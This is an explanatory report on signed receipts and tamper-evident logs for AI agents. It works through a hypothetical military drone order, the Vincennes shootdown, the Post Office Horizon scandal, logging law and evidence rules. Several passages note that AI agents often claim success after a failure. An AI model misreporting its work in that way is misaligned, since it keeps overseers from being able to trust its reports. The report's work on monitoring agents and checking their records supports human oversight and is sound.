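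Asking for approval more often can weaken human review. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that weak human review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases, the user had let the agent act without asking, often because the alternative was hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt showed a command but not what it would do to the files. An alarm that read "input hash mismatch" would be just as unhelpful, whereas "Instruction: drone 7. Receipt: drone 4" would let the operator see the error at once.

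Some evidence supports showing people the records instead of a verdict. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), people checked AI answers more efficiently, with no loss of accuracy, when they saw either the source passages or a language model's explanation. However, the explanations made people rely more on some of the AI's answers. None of these studies tested receipts, so we can only guess how operators would treat a "verified" mark based on them.

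### Keys, old tools and stored data

Every service that signs receipts needs a key, and someone has to publish the public half, replace the key from time to time and revoke it if it is stolen. In Sello, a replacement key gets a new identifier, and the old public key stays in the registry so that people can still check receipts signed with it. A headquarters with 40 services that replaced their keys every year would have 200 public keys to maintain in five years. The principal's key needs a backup because the first version of Sello cannot recover a lost key, but each backup is another copy that a thief could steal.

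Existing tools do not produce receipts, but a vendor can add them easily because all the changes are on its own side. Kuan's halo-record package wraps an agent with one line of Python, and adapters can import records from common monitoring tools and gateway logs. A signature from the receiving service, however, requires a change to that service. If nobody can change an old drone control system, the headquarters could put a small signing program in front of it, but the receipts would then show only what passed through that program.

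The parties also have to agree on a format. Kuan publishes his and welcomes copies of it. He says an incompatible version from a large platform would mostly prove that the market values such evidence. But a headquarters whose services used different formats would have more work, because its checker would have to read every format and match their fields.

Keeping records creates a privacy problem. A full log of the drone orders would show an adversary where the headquarters had been looking. halo-record redacts its summaries by searching for common patterns of secrets and personal data. It would probably catch a password or a card number, but could easily miss a sentence that gave away a patrol's route.

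Shi and DiFranzo recommend different views of the same record for different readers, because a full trace can expose sensitive data and a short summary can omit the evidence needed to dispute a decision. They also cite research in which record-keeping raised concerns about surveillance and met resistance. The drone log would record the operators' work as well as the agent's.

Deletion is awkward when the receipts are in a public append-only log. The principal can't remove a single receipt, but can make all of them unreadable by destroying the private key. This doesn't work if one order must be deleted while the rest stay readable for an inquiry.

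### Who would pay?

Most of the burden falls on the receiving service. It has to add the software, guard the key and answer for what it has signed, while the principal of somebody else's agent benefits. Figuera writes that services had no reason to issue receipts in 2026 and puts adoption at zero.

He suggests three ways this could change. Regulators could require receipts, payment systems for agents could pay only the services that issue them, or customers could pay more for services they can check. All three depend on other people's decisions, and the last also requires customers to understand what a receipt is worth.

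Kuan sees more demand. He told Help Net Security that vendors adopt verifiable logs "because it closes deals", since a customer's security team has little reason to trust a vendor's own logs. He also said that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, now requires tamper-evident logging and that insurers are starting to ask about it. Kuan plans to sell a witness service, so he has a commercial interest in this account. The demand he describes is also for logs that the agent's vendor keeps and a witness protects, which a vendor can provide without receiving services signing anything.

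The EU's AI Act creates a legal duty to keep logs, which Help Net Security's *What the EU AI Act requires for AI agent logging* sets out. It applies to high-risk systems, such as agents that score credit applications or triage emergency calls. Four articles matter most:

- Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and major changes, and support monitoring by the supplier and by the organisation that uses the system.
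- Article 13 requires instructions for collecting and interpreting the logs.
- Articles 19 and 26 require suppliers and users of the system to keep logs for at least six months.

Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, although authorities have to take a company's size into account.

Article 12 does not require tamper resistance or prescribe a format. A developer of a product that signs agent logs argues that a chain of signatures made with a key outside the agent's control would satisfy Article 12. No finished technical standard confirms this, and two drafts, prEN 18229-1 and ISO/IEC DIS 24970, were still in progress when the developer wrote. An ordinary runtime log might also be enough, since the duty falls on those who supply and use the high-risk system, not on every service it calls.

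The duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act also excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not oblige anyone to log the order to drone 7. The headquarters would have to require receipts in its contract for the drone control service and pay for them itself.

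## What would receipts require on military networks?

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all of the roughly 290 people on board. The crew had mistaken the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter. Shortly before firing, the captain heard reports that the aircraft was descending towards his ship. But the ship's computers recorded a steady climb from take-off until the missiles hit, according to the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988).

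### A correct record that nobody consulted

The ship's radar and command computers wrote their data to magnetic tape. The table compares some of this data with what crew members said at the time or remembered afterwards. Distances are in nautical miles.

| Time (UTC) | Distance | Altitude on the tapes | Crew's account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 06:51 | 29 miles | 7,000 feet | A radio warning to the aircraft gave 7,000 feet |
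| 06:52 | 20 miles | About 10,000 feet | A radio warning gave 10,000 feet, but one operator recalled that the altitude had begun to fall |
| 06:53 | 15 miles | About 11,000 feet | An air controller recalled 7,700 feet |
| 06:54:22 (launch) | 10 miles | 12,950 feet | An operator recalled 7,800 feet |
| 06:54:43 (impact) | 8 miles | 13,500 feet | Two operators recalled 7,000 feet |

A petty officer kept announcing over an internal voice circuit that the aircraft was descending, although his own display would have shown it climbing. The captain's air defence adviser had the same figures in front of him but did not check them. He told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people". The captain relied on these advisers and on a large screen that could not show altitude in real time.

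The tapes settled the question within days. A courier took them off the ship on 5 July, and another Navy command in Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for them the next day and produced its first results on 8 July. The crew of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had also seen the aircraft climbing. Before those results, the false account of a descending aircraft had spread up the chain of command. More than nine hours after the shooting, the Vincennes was still reporting in writing that the aircraft had been at 7,800 feet and descending. It did fall through 7,800 feet, but 33 seconds after the first missile hit. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff had also told the public that the plane was diving, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

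The same data had been available before the captain fired. The ship's computers were broadcasting the rising altitude to other vessels over Link 11, a naval data link. But the task force commander, who had approved the engagement, had no usable real-time link and could not check what the Vincennes told him. Signing the altitude data would not have helped, because nobody had altered or disputed them. Someone needed to compare the spoken report with the data, and the captain needed to see the result before he fired. The investigators recommended adding altitude to the large screens.

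Senior officers disagreed about how much the false reports mattered. The general who headed US Central Command thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs thought it was unlikely to have been decisive, since the aircraft was still approaching and had not answered any warnings.

The investigation never fully explained the error. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* attributes it to a change of track number. The airliner had briefly been track 4474 before the computers switched it to 4131, the number the Sides had given it. When the captain asked about 4474, that number already belonged to a US Navy jet elsewhere, and he was told that 4474 was descending, which was true of the jet. The 1988 investigation concluded that track numbers had not been mixed up on the data link, but its timeline shows that an operator briefly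 selected track 4474 at 06:52, when the number belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away. If the later explanation is right, the captain received accurate data about the wrong aircraft, much as if someone had offered a valid receipt for drone 4 as proof about drone 7.

The tapes were also incomplete. Nobody could extract data from the display system that the captain and his two main advisers used, so investigators could not establish what those three had done at their consoles.

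### What current policy requires

The main US policy on military autonomy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires weapon systems to use technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". It also repeats the department's five ethical principles for AI. One of them, "traceable", requires personnel to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, including through auditable methods, data sources and design documents.

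Neither passage mentions logs, signatures or an outside record-keeper. The traceable principle mainly concerns how people built the system and how it works, so good design documents might largely meet it even if no one recorded a particular order. The directive also excludes unarmed platforms, so it would not cover drone 7, the surveillance drone in the example, unless the drone carried a weapon such as a missile.

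This text may already be out of date. Edwards (2026) reported in *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* that President Trump ordered national security agencies in June 2026 to adopt AI faster. The order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update its policy on autonomous weapons, according to *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, Formosa Deportiva's Spanish version of a Bloomberg story. The order has a section on "accountability", but in Edwards' summary it covers censorship, bias, unlawful surveillance and privacy, not records of what an AI system did.

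The most detailed advice on agents' logs comes from six cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. CISA (2026), the US civilian cyber security agency, announced their joint guidance on 1 May. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) is addressed to governments, industry and operators of critical infrastructure, and makes recommendations rather than rules. Several of them concern records:

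- Log tool use by default, and store the results in a form that people can read.
- Keep agents in separate environments from which they cannot write to the logs.
- Hold any request to delete logs until a person has approved it.
- Use several independent monitoring systems to compare agents' reports with system logs.

The last recommendation is close to the method this report describes. But "independent" here refers to the monitoring systems, and the guidance does not ask for an outside party to hold the logs. It recommends cryptographic signatures for commands and instructions, but not for log entries. A headquarters that followed it could prove who ordered drone 7 to area B but still have an unsigned record of what the control service did.

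The guidance also recommends mutual TLS, in which both ends of a connection prove their identity, "to ensure non-repudiation". TLS doesn't achieve this for the messages themselves, because both ends share the keys that protect them. As with a message authentication code, a board of inquiry could not tell which end had written a message.

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would almost certainly exclude sending a drone to watch over a patrol.

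### What is public about one military network of agents

Military use already goes further than this advice. On 25 June 2026, the Pentagon announced new AI tools for battle management, decision support and targeting. Its chief AI officer described them as "an interoperable network of AI agents" that gives commanders faster access to information, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a republished Bloomberg story. A Pentagon official said the department's AI does not select or strike targets on its own.

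The published statements cover speed and human judgement but not how the network records its agents' actions, so readers cannot tell from them whether an inquiry could reconstruct those actions.

Targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". In current practice, as the doctrine presents it, a person starts each action and so knows at least what they ordered. A person who just monitors the system may know only what its own reports and records show.

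### Working without a link

Sello and similar designs assume that services can reach a log. Military units often can't, because an adversary jams their radios, the terrain blocks the signal, or they keep silent to avoid detection.

Suppose a forward post runs its own drone control service and has no link to headquarters from 14:00 to 20:00. Before the link goes down, headquarters stores the latest hash from the service's hash chain of signed receipts and sends the post a random number, which the service includes in its next receipt. During the outage, the service can still sign receipts and add them to the chain. When the link returns, it sends headquarters its receipts and the latest hash.

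Nobody at the post could have known the random number before 14:00, so the service must have created the later entries after that time. The headquarters knows that the entries existed by 20:00. Within those six hours, the post's own clock is the only evidence for the time on any receipt. Anyone who controlled the machine and its key could have replaced an order to area B with an order to area C and rebuilt the chain. Erasing each key after use would protect only the entries made before someone took over the machine.

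Other units could shorten this unchecked period. Whenever the post sends an order to drone 7, it could attach the latest hash, and the drone could pass the hash to any friendly station it flies near. If someone at the post later rewrote the order, the chain would no longer match the hash the drone had delivered. This works only if the post cannot change what the drone has stored.

The Vincennes tapes had a similar unchecked period while they stayed on the ship from 3 to 5 July. Nothing in the investigation suggests that anyone tampered with them. Today, a crew could radio a hash of the data within minutes, and investigators could then rule out later changes.

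Gates also work less well without a link. A gate at the post can check a signature if it already has the right public key, but it cannot check whether headquarters has since revoked that key. Someone has to decide in advance whether the gate should block the action in that case or allow it with a warning. The Five Eyes guidance recommends that agents stop and refer uncertain cases to a person. At an isolated post, this requires someone on site with the authority to decide.

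### When the enemy captures a key

An enemy who overruns the post may capture the control service's signing key, or a working machine that will sign whatever he enters. He could then sign a false receipt that places drone 7 over area B. A gate elsewhere might accept the receipt and release the message that sends a patrol to area B.

Headquarters can revoke the key, but Sello then rejects every receipt logged after the revocation, a rule that suits units with a constant connection. If the enemy captured the post at 18:00 and a soldier escaped with copies of the afternoon's genuine receipts, those receipts would reach the log only after the revocation, and Sello would reject them all.

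A better rule for such units would use the hashes that outsiders received before the capture. If drone 7 delivered a hash at 17:30, the headquarters could accept every receipt leading up to it, unless the enemy had got into the machine earlier. The headquarters would treat later receipts as unproven and look for other evidence, such as the aircraft's own records.

Several precautions would limit the damage:

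- Give each device its own key. If ten posts share a secret key for authentication codes, losing one post compromises all ten.
- Issue keys for one mission and let them expire. A key that expires at midnight is of little use to the enemy the next day, provided that checkers don't rely only on the time written in the receipt.
- Keep the principal's private key at the headquarters. The post can then encrypt receipts that its own equipment cannot read afterwards, although it also has to delete or protect the original orders.

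Directive 3000.09 requires anti-tamper mechanisms for the weapon systems it covers. If an enemy captures the equipment, a tamper-resistant chip may delay them long enough for headquarters to revoke the signing key. But the enemy could work on the chip in their own laboratory, with the same physical access as a host that attacks processors it owns.

### What a log reveals without its contents

Encryption hides a receipt's contents, but Sello's readable headers still let anyone with access to the log count each service's receipts. Suppose the drone control service usually issues about 12 receipts an hour, and one night the number rises to 90. An adversary could infer that an operation was about to start. If each post had its own key, the adversary could also see which post had become busy.

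A military log would therefore have to be on a restricted network, but an intruder or an untrustworthy insider could still read it. The services could also issue dummy receipts to keep the total constant. To hide the jump from 12 to 90, they would have to issue at least 90 receipts an hour, including dummies, at all times.

It takes fewer resources to keep the receipts at the headquarters and send outsiders only a hash every ten minutes, whether or not anything has happened. The hash looks random, and its timing reveals nothing about activity. Many designs, including halo-record, also send the number of entries, which would again reveal the tempo. The headquarters could leave out the count or add dummy entries so that it rises at a steady rate. Units under radio silence couldn't send even the hash, because an adversary can locate a transmitter without understanding the message.

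### Approved algorithms on a slow radio

Most proposals for receipts use Ed25519, a common method that produces 64-byte signatures. The US National Security Agency (NSA) does not include it in the Commercial National Security Algorithm Suite 2.0, its list of approved algorithms for national security systems. For general use, the suite specifies ML-DSA-87, a signature method designed to resist quantum computers. It also allows LMS and XMSS signatures, but only for software and firmware. The older suite it replaces allowed RSA and ECDSA signatures but also excluded Ed25519.

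A US military version of these receipts would therefore need a different signature, which is 4,627 bytes long. That length hardly matters on a fast network. The table shows how long each item would take to send over a radio link of 2,400 bits per second, without error correction or other overhead.

| Item | Size | Time to send |
|---|---|---|
| Latest hash of a log, using the approved SHA-384 | 48 bytes | 0.16 seconds |
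| Sello receipt as Figuera measured it | 467 bytes | 1.6 seconds |
| ML-DSA-87 signature alone | 4,627 bytes | 15.4 seconds |
| The same receipt with ML-DSA-87 in place of a 64-byte signature | 5,030 bytes | 16.8 seconds |

Sending the 14 receipts in the earlier reconciliation example would take 22 seconds at their original size and almost four minutes with the new signatures. During that time, the link could carry no orders or position reports. The actual time would be longer, because ML-KEM-1024, the suite's approved method for setting up encryption keys, would add about 1.5 kilobytes to every encrypted receipt.

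The control service could instead combine the hour's 14 receipts in a Merkle tree, sign only the root, and send the receipts without individual signatures. This would take about 34 seconds, and the headquarters could recompute the root from the receipts. But nobody could verify a receipt until the service had signed the batch, so a gate waiting to release a message to a patrol might need an individual signature, which would take 15 seconds to arrive.

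If even 34 seconds is too long, the post can send just the 48-byte hash by radio and deliver the signed receipts later over a faster link. The headquarters could then detect any changes made to the receipts after the hash was sent, but would not know what the agent had done until the receipts arrived.

### Records that cross classification levels

The agent, the control service and the people who check the receipts may be on networks with different levels of secrecy. For example, the order to drone 7 might start on a secret network and pass to a control service on a less protected one. Militaries connect such networks through systems called guards, which inspect each message and block or remove anything that should not cross.

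Receipts don't fit this arrangement well. A guard can't inspect an encrypted receipt, so it would have to block the receipt or trust the sender. If the guard removes a classified field from a readable receipt, the signature no longer matches. Replacing the field with a plain hash isn't safe either, because someone could guess a value like "area B", hash it, and see that it matches.

The service could solve the last two problems by adding a secret random value to each field before hashing it, and signing the list of hashes. The guard could remove the area and its random value but leave the hash. A checker on the lower network could still verify the signature, the time and the status. A cleared investigator with the missing field and its random value could confirm that they match the hash.

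Some connections also carry data in only one direction. If receipts can move up to the secret network but nothing can come back, only people on that network can compare the two sides' lists. The result may be secret, so the operator of the drone service might never learn that a receipt was missing.

In the Vincennes investigation, for example, some intelligence findings relied on documents classified higher than the report. Central Command kept those documents in a special security office, and the report only referred to them. Readers without access to that office had to trust the investigators' account of them.

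### Who could be the witness?

In a military hierarchy, most possible witnesses for the headquarters' log answer to a commander who also has authority over the headquarters. That commander could order the headquarters and the witnesses to change their records.

Another command is the most practical choice of witness. It already has secure networks, cleared staff and people on duty at night. The Dahlgren analysis shows that a command can establish facts that embarrass its own service. But Dahlgren's technical team worked with the Navy office responsible for Aegis, the ship's combat system, and that office had an interest in the finding that Aegis had worked as designed. The Sides crew's testimony supported the altitude data, so the finding did not depend on Dahlgren's team alone. A command that had no part in the operation and no responsibility for the equipment would be a better witness.

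An inspector general is more independent, because the office investigates the organisation and does not take part in operations. In the United States, the Defense Department's inspector general also reports to Congress. By law, the secretary of defence can stop some of the office's investigations on national security grounds, but Congress must then be told. The office could not easily run a service for units in combat, but storing a hash every ten minutes needs only a small automated system.

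An ally is the hardest of the three to pressure, since no military commander can order another country to alter its records. In 1988, the British frigate HMS Beaver joined Link 11 at 06:49, before the Vincennes broadcast the airliner's rising altitude. A recording on the British ship could have shown what the American computers were sending before the Vincennes launched its missiles, without relying on the Vincennes's own tapes. But investigators had no data tapes from any ship other than the Vincennes.

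Using an ally has its own risks. The ally may be taking part in the same operation and have the same reasons to hide a mistake. It could also refuse to release its records during a political dispute, or learn about operations that the headquarters had not meant to share. Sending only hashes, at fixed times, would largely prevent the ally from learning about those operations, but it would need access to the orders if it also had to examine the receipts.

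The headquarters could use all three witnesses and require countersignatures from any two. The log would then still work if one witness was unreachable, and a superior who controlled only the other command could not get a second version approved. On the slow radio link, two ML-DSA-87 countersignatures would take about 31 seconds to arrive. The witnesses could instead store the hash immediately and send their signatures when a faster link was available.

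## How much weight should a system record carry when it is disputed?

On the Vincennes, the ship's data were right and the crew were wrong. In the British Post Office scandal, courts spent years accepting incorrect computer records over the accounts of people who were often right.

### The Post Office Horizon case

In 2000 the Post Office introduced Horizon, an accounting system from Fujitsu, in all its branches. Self-employed managers called subpostmasters ran most of these branches. When a branch held less cash than Horizon calculated it should, the Post Office usually treated the difference as money the subpostmaster owed. It prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft or false accounting, using Horizon's figures as the main evidence.

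A group of subpostmasters sued, and the High Court's *Judgment (No.6) “Horizon Issues”* (2019) examined the system itself. Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version was not "remotely robust" and that the online version still had a significant number of bugs. He also found a material risk that the software had caused shortfalls in branch accounts. An appendix, *Summary of Bugs, Errors, Defects* (2019), lists the faults and the years they occurred.

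One Horizon fault is named after Dalmellington, in Scotland. In 2015, someone at a branch there tried to record a transfer of £8,000 in cash. The screen did not clear, so the person pressed the key again, and Horizon recorded the transfer four times. The accounts then showed £24,000 that did not exist.

Fraser also found that Fujitsu's staff could add, change and delete branch data remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge, which the Post Office had long denied. In the original version of Horizon, some entries that staff added looked as if the branch had made them, and Fujitsu's logs did not fully show what its staff had changed.

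The Post Office agreed a payout with 557 claimants in 2019, and in 2024 Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions in a single Act. A public inquiry concluded, in the first volume of its final report in July 2025, that Post Office employees knew, or should have known, that the original system could make errors, while the Post Office maintained that the system's data were always accurate.

### Which of these faults would signatures have exposed?

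Signatures and hash chains would have helped with the remote changes but not with the bugs. The table describes a hypothetical setup in which each branch signed its own entries with a key Fujitsu could not use, and an outside body stored the latest hash of each branch's log.

| Fault | Effect of signatures and outside hashes |
|---|---|
| Fujitsu adds an entry that appears to come from the branch | The entry lacks the branch's signature, so a checker can detect it |
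| Fujitsu changes or deletes an entry after the outside body has stored the hash | The log no longer matches the stored hash |
| Horizon records one transfer of £8,000 four times | All four entries have valid signatures, and the false £24,000 stays in the accounts |
| The branch's accounts balance but the central accounts show a shortfall | Both totals remain as signed, which preserves the evidence that they disagree |

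The assumption about the key is hard to meet, because Fujitsu wrote the software that would have used it. A dishonest or faulty version could have used the branch's key to sign an entry that nobody in the branch had made. To prevent this, the subpostmaster would have needed a separate device that displayed each entry before signing it.

In the case of the Dalmellington fault, signatures might have made the subpostmaster's position worse. A prosecutor could have told the court that the branch's own key had signed all four transfers and that nobody had altered them since. Both statements would have been true but irrelevant to whether the cash existed.

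### The English presumption about computers

In criminal cases in England and Wales, courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025). The defendant has to find that evidence, which is usually in a system that someone else controls.

The law used to be stricter. Under section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, anyone relying on computer evidence had to show that nobody had used the computer improperly, that it was operating properly at the time, and that any faults had not affected the output. Parliament repealed the section in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation. In a House of Lords debate in February 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti argued that the presumption that computers work properly had in effect reversed the burden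 of proof in some cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026).

Chakrabarti's amendment would have restored section 69. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted that the presumption could create "an enormous obstacle for defendants" but objected that the amendment was too broad. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 5 Baroness Levitt contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*, she argued that criminal courts receive text messages, medical records and vehicle licensing printouts every day, and that a duty to prove every device worked could bring them to a standstill. She saw a much better case for a rule limited to convictions based solely or mainly on computer evidence. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment.

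By the next debate, on 10 March 2026, the government planned to act through the Criminal Procedure Rules, which govern how criminal courts handle cases. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Arbuthnot, who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, complained that this left the presumption in place. Baroness Kidron asked how people could contest a record without proper access to the system that produced it.

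The reform has moved slowly since then. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *Minutes* (2026) for 12 June contain no item on computer evidence, although the committee signed a set of rule changes that day. In September 2026 the ministry's page still listed no outcome for its call for evidence, which had closed in April 2025.

The government disputes how much the presumption contributed to the scandal. When the call for evidence opened, the technology news site DIGIT reported that ministers attributed the Post Office convictions to deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. A different presumption would not stop a party from misleading the court, but this one allowed prosecutors to say nothing about Horizon's faults. If they had been required to show that Horizon was working, they would have had to present evidence about its faults or lie about them.

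According to EWI, a professional body for expert witnesses, the ministry wants any change to cover evidence that software generates but not evidence that a device merely records. A receipt from the drone control service would probably be covered, because software decides when to write "success", but a photograph from the aircraft's camera probably would not. Signatures would still not be sufficient if the section 69 test were restored, because a well-protected key helps to show that nobody interfered with a record but provides no evidence that the control service was operating properly.

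### Authentication in American courts

US federal courts have no general presumption of this kind, but since 1 December 2017 they have made it easier to introduce machine records. Under the *Federal Rules of Evidence*, a party normally has to show that an item is what the party claims it is, often by calling a witness. Two additions to Rule 902 allow a written certificate from a qualified person instead:

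- Rule 902(13) covers records generated by an electronic process or system that "produces an accurate result". Joseph, in *Self-Authentication of Electronic Evidence*, gives the examples of data from an app and the entry and exit records of a security system.
- Rule 902(14) covers digital copies of data from a device, such as a phone or a hard drive. The expert usually compares the hash of the copy with the hash of the original.

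The party offering the record must notify the other side in time for it to examine the record and the certificate before trial. If the other side raises no genuine objection, nobody has to pay a technician to testify in court about how the log works.

JD Supra's *Strategic Implications of Amendments to the Federal Rules of Evidence* points out that these certificates address only authenticity, which the phrase "accurate result" can obscure. The certifier vouches for the process in general, and the court accepts that the record came from that process without deciding whether this particular entry is true. A Fujitsu engineer could have certified in good faith that Horizon normally added up correctly, and the £24,000 would still have been wrong.

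In the drone example, a certificate under Rule 902(13) could get the control service's receipt into evidence without a live witness. The opposing party could still argue that the order never reached the aircraft. The certificate improves on the English presumption by naming someone who has vouched for the system and whom the other side can try to question.

### Why the record usually ranks above the agent's account

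When an agent's statement conflicts with an execution log, there are good reasons to start with the log. The software that writes the log has no task of its own to report as complete, and it fills in the same fields whether a call succeeds or fails. Agents often claim success after a failure.

A recorder's errors are also easier to reproduce than a language model's. An engineer can send the same input to the same version of the software, often see the same wrong entry, and then work out which other records the fault affects. A language model given the same conversation twice may produce a correct report once and a false one the next time. However, some software faults depend on timing and are hard to reproduce, and the company that runs a recorder may have motives even though the recorder has none.

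The starting preference for the system record should be weaker when the agent reports a failure. Agents are known to overstate success, so a report of failure goes against that tendency. The report may also reflect an error message that the control service never saw.

A record's overall reliability is a poor guide to its reliability in a dispute. If a control service issues "accepted" receipts for 10,000 orders and ten are wrong, the record is right 99.9% of the time. Suppose the agent correctly reports failure in those ten cases and wrongly reports failure in 30 others. The record is then right in 30 of the 40 disputed cases, or 75%.

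receipts that are right, among disputed ones = 30 / (30 + 10) = 75%

If the agent wrongly reported failure only five times, the receipt would be right in just a third of the disputes. Defending Horizon on the grounds that it handled millions of transactions correctly has the same flaw. The subpostmasters were contesting a small number of entries, and the system's errors were most likely to be among them.

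### How far the objections can be answered

Two records may agree because they share a fault, such as a bug in the code that converts coordinates for both. A checker can send a test order with known coordinates and compare the result with a paper map or with software from another supplier. Tests can't rule out a fault that appears only in conditions nobody has thought to test. Similar complaints from unconnected users are also evidence of a fault, but only if someone collects them. Many subpostmasters recalled the Post Office telling them that nobody else was having problems.

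Wrong clocks are easier to deal with, because a checker can often measure the error. Suppose the headquarters' gateway forwarded the order at 14:28:05 and received the reply at 14:28:07, but the receipt is stamped 14:32:06. The service must have handled the order during those two seconds, so its clock was about four minutes ahead of the gateway's. Only a third clock can show which of the two was wrong. The correction is reliable only for entries made close to that exchange, because someone may have reset a clock later. If the dispute is about which event in a single log came first, the sequence numbers or the hash chain can settle it without any clock.

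A record may also attribute an action to the wrong person or system. A technician could have installed the control service's key on a training simulator, or two operators could have shared a login. Giving each device and person a separate key reduces the problem, as does keeping a dated list of where each key was installed. The checker can then compare the attribution with other evidence. If a log shows that an operator entered an order at a console, the building's door records should show that the operator was inside. If several people shared a login and were all in the room, the log alone can't show which of them entered the order.

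A record is sometimes too terse to interpret. The service can guard against this by publishing a definition of every status and keeping the original requests and replies. If it did neither, and no other record makes the receipt's meaning clear, the receipt should carry no weight on the disputed point, even if its signature is valid.

### What a person needs to contest a record

Kidron's question applies to an operator whom an inquiry blames for leaving area B unwatched. The operator can't contest the control service's record by inspecting its signature. She needs evidence from four places:

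- **The raw entries.** She needs every entry for the period, including errors, retries and corrections, because a summary would have hidden the fact that four identical transfers at Dalmellington came from one transaction. Fujitsu held Horizon's detailed audit data, and subpostmasters had no direct access to them.
- **The recorder's version and known faults.** The developer should identify the software that was running at the time and disclose the errors it knew about. Fujitsu kept such a list, the Known Error Log, but the Post Office at first resisted handing it over in the litigation.
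- **The key history.** This should show who created the key, where it was stored, who could use it, and when anyone replaced or revoked it. It should cover remote access to the machine too, since an intruder or a supplier's engineer may be able to make the key sign without copying it.
- **A second record from a different party.** The radio company's log or a ground radar track could contradict the control service without relying on its software or its staff.

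Information about how a system works has to exist before its records are disputed. Lord Beamish told the House of Lords that when he first raised concerns about Capture, an accounting program that some branches used before Horizon, the Post Office said it had no information on it. Campaigners had to rely on people who came forward to help them piece together how the program worked. In March 2026, the first Capture case was on its way to the Court of Appeal, but the person convicted had already died.

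If the organisation that keeps the record won't supply this material, an inquiry should give the record less weight instead of asking the operator to prove a fault she can't see. Applying this rule to every routine log entry would create the burden that worries the British government. The inquiry could apply it only when the record is the main evidence against someone who gives a specific reason to doubt it.

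### Three statements about drone 7

Suppose the control service's receipt for the order to drone 7 has the status "accepted", the agent reports "failed", and a technician insists that the aircraft never moved. All three accounts can be true, even though they appear to conflict.

Drone 7 has landed at an airstrip in area A for a new battery. At 14:32:06 the control service accepts the order and queues it until the aircraft is ready, but its reply gets lost. At 14:32:35 the runtime stops waiting and returns an error to the agent, which reports that the call failed. The technician standing beside the aircraft sees it stay on the ground until 15:00.

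| Statement | The event it concerns | A record that could confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| "Accepted" | The control service put the order in its queue | The service's queue, with the definition of "accepted" |
| "Failed" | The runtime received no reply within 30 seconds | The runtime's log of the error |
| "Never moved" | The aircraft stayed on the ground until 15:00 | The airstrip's maintenance record or the aircraft's motor data |

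A fixed ranking of the three sources would mislead the operator. If she relied on the receipt alone, she might tell a patrol that drone 7 was on its way to area B. If she relied on the agent, she might send drone 4 there without knowing that the first order was still in the queue and drone 7 would leave once it had a new battery. From the technician, she would correctly learn that nothing was watching area B, but not that the order was still live. She needs to ask the control service for the order's current state, and cancel it if she decides to use another aircraft.

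The disagreement would be real if the service's log listed drone 7 as having taken off at 14:40, because the log would then contradict the technician's account. The operator would have to check whether the technician had been standing beside drone 7 or drone 4, whether the service's clock was right, and whether that entry was based on a sensor on the aircraft or only on the command to start its motors.
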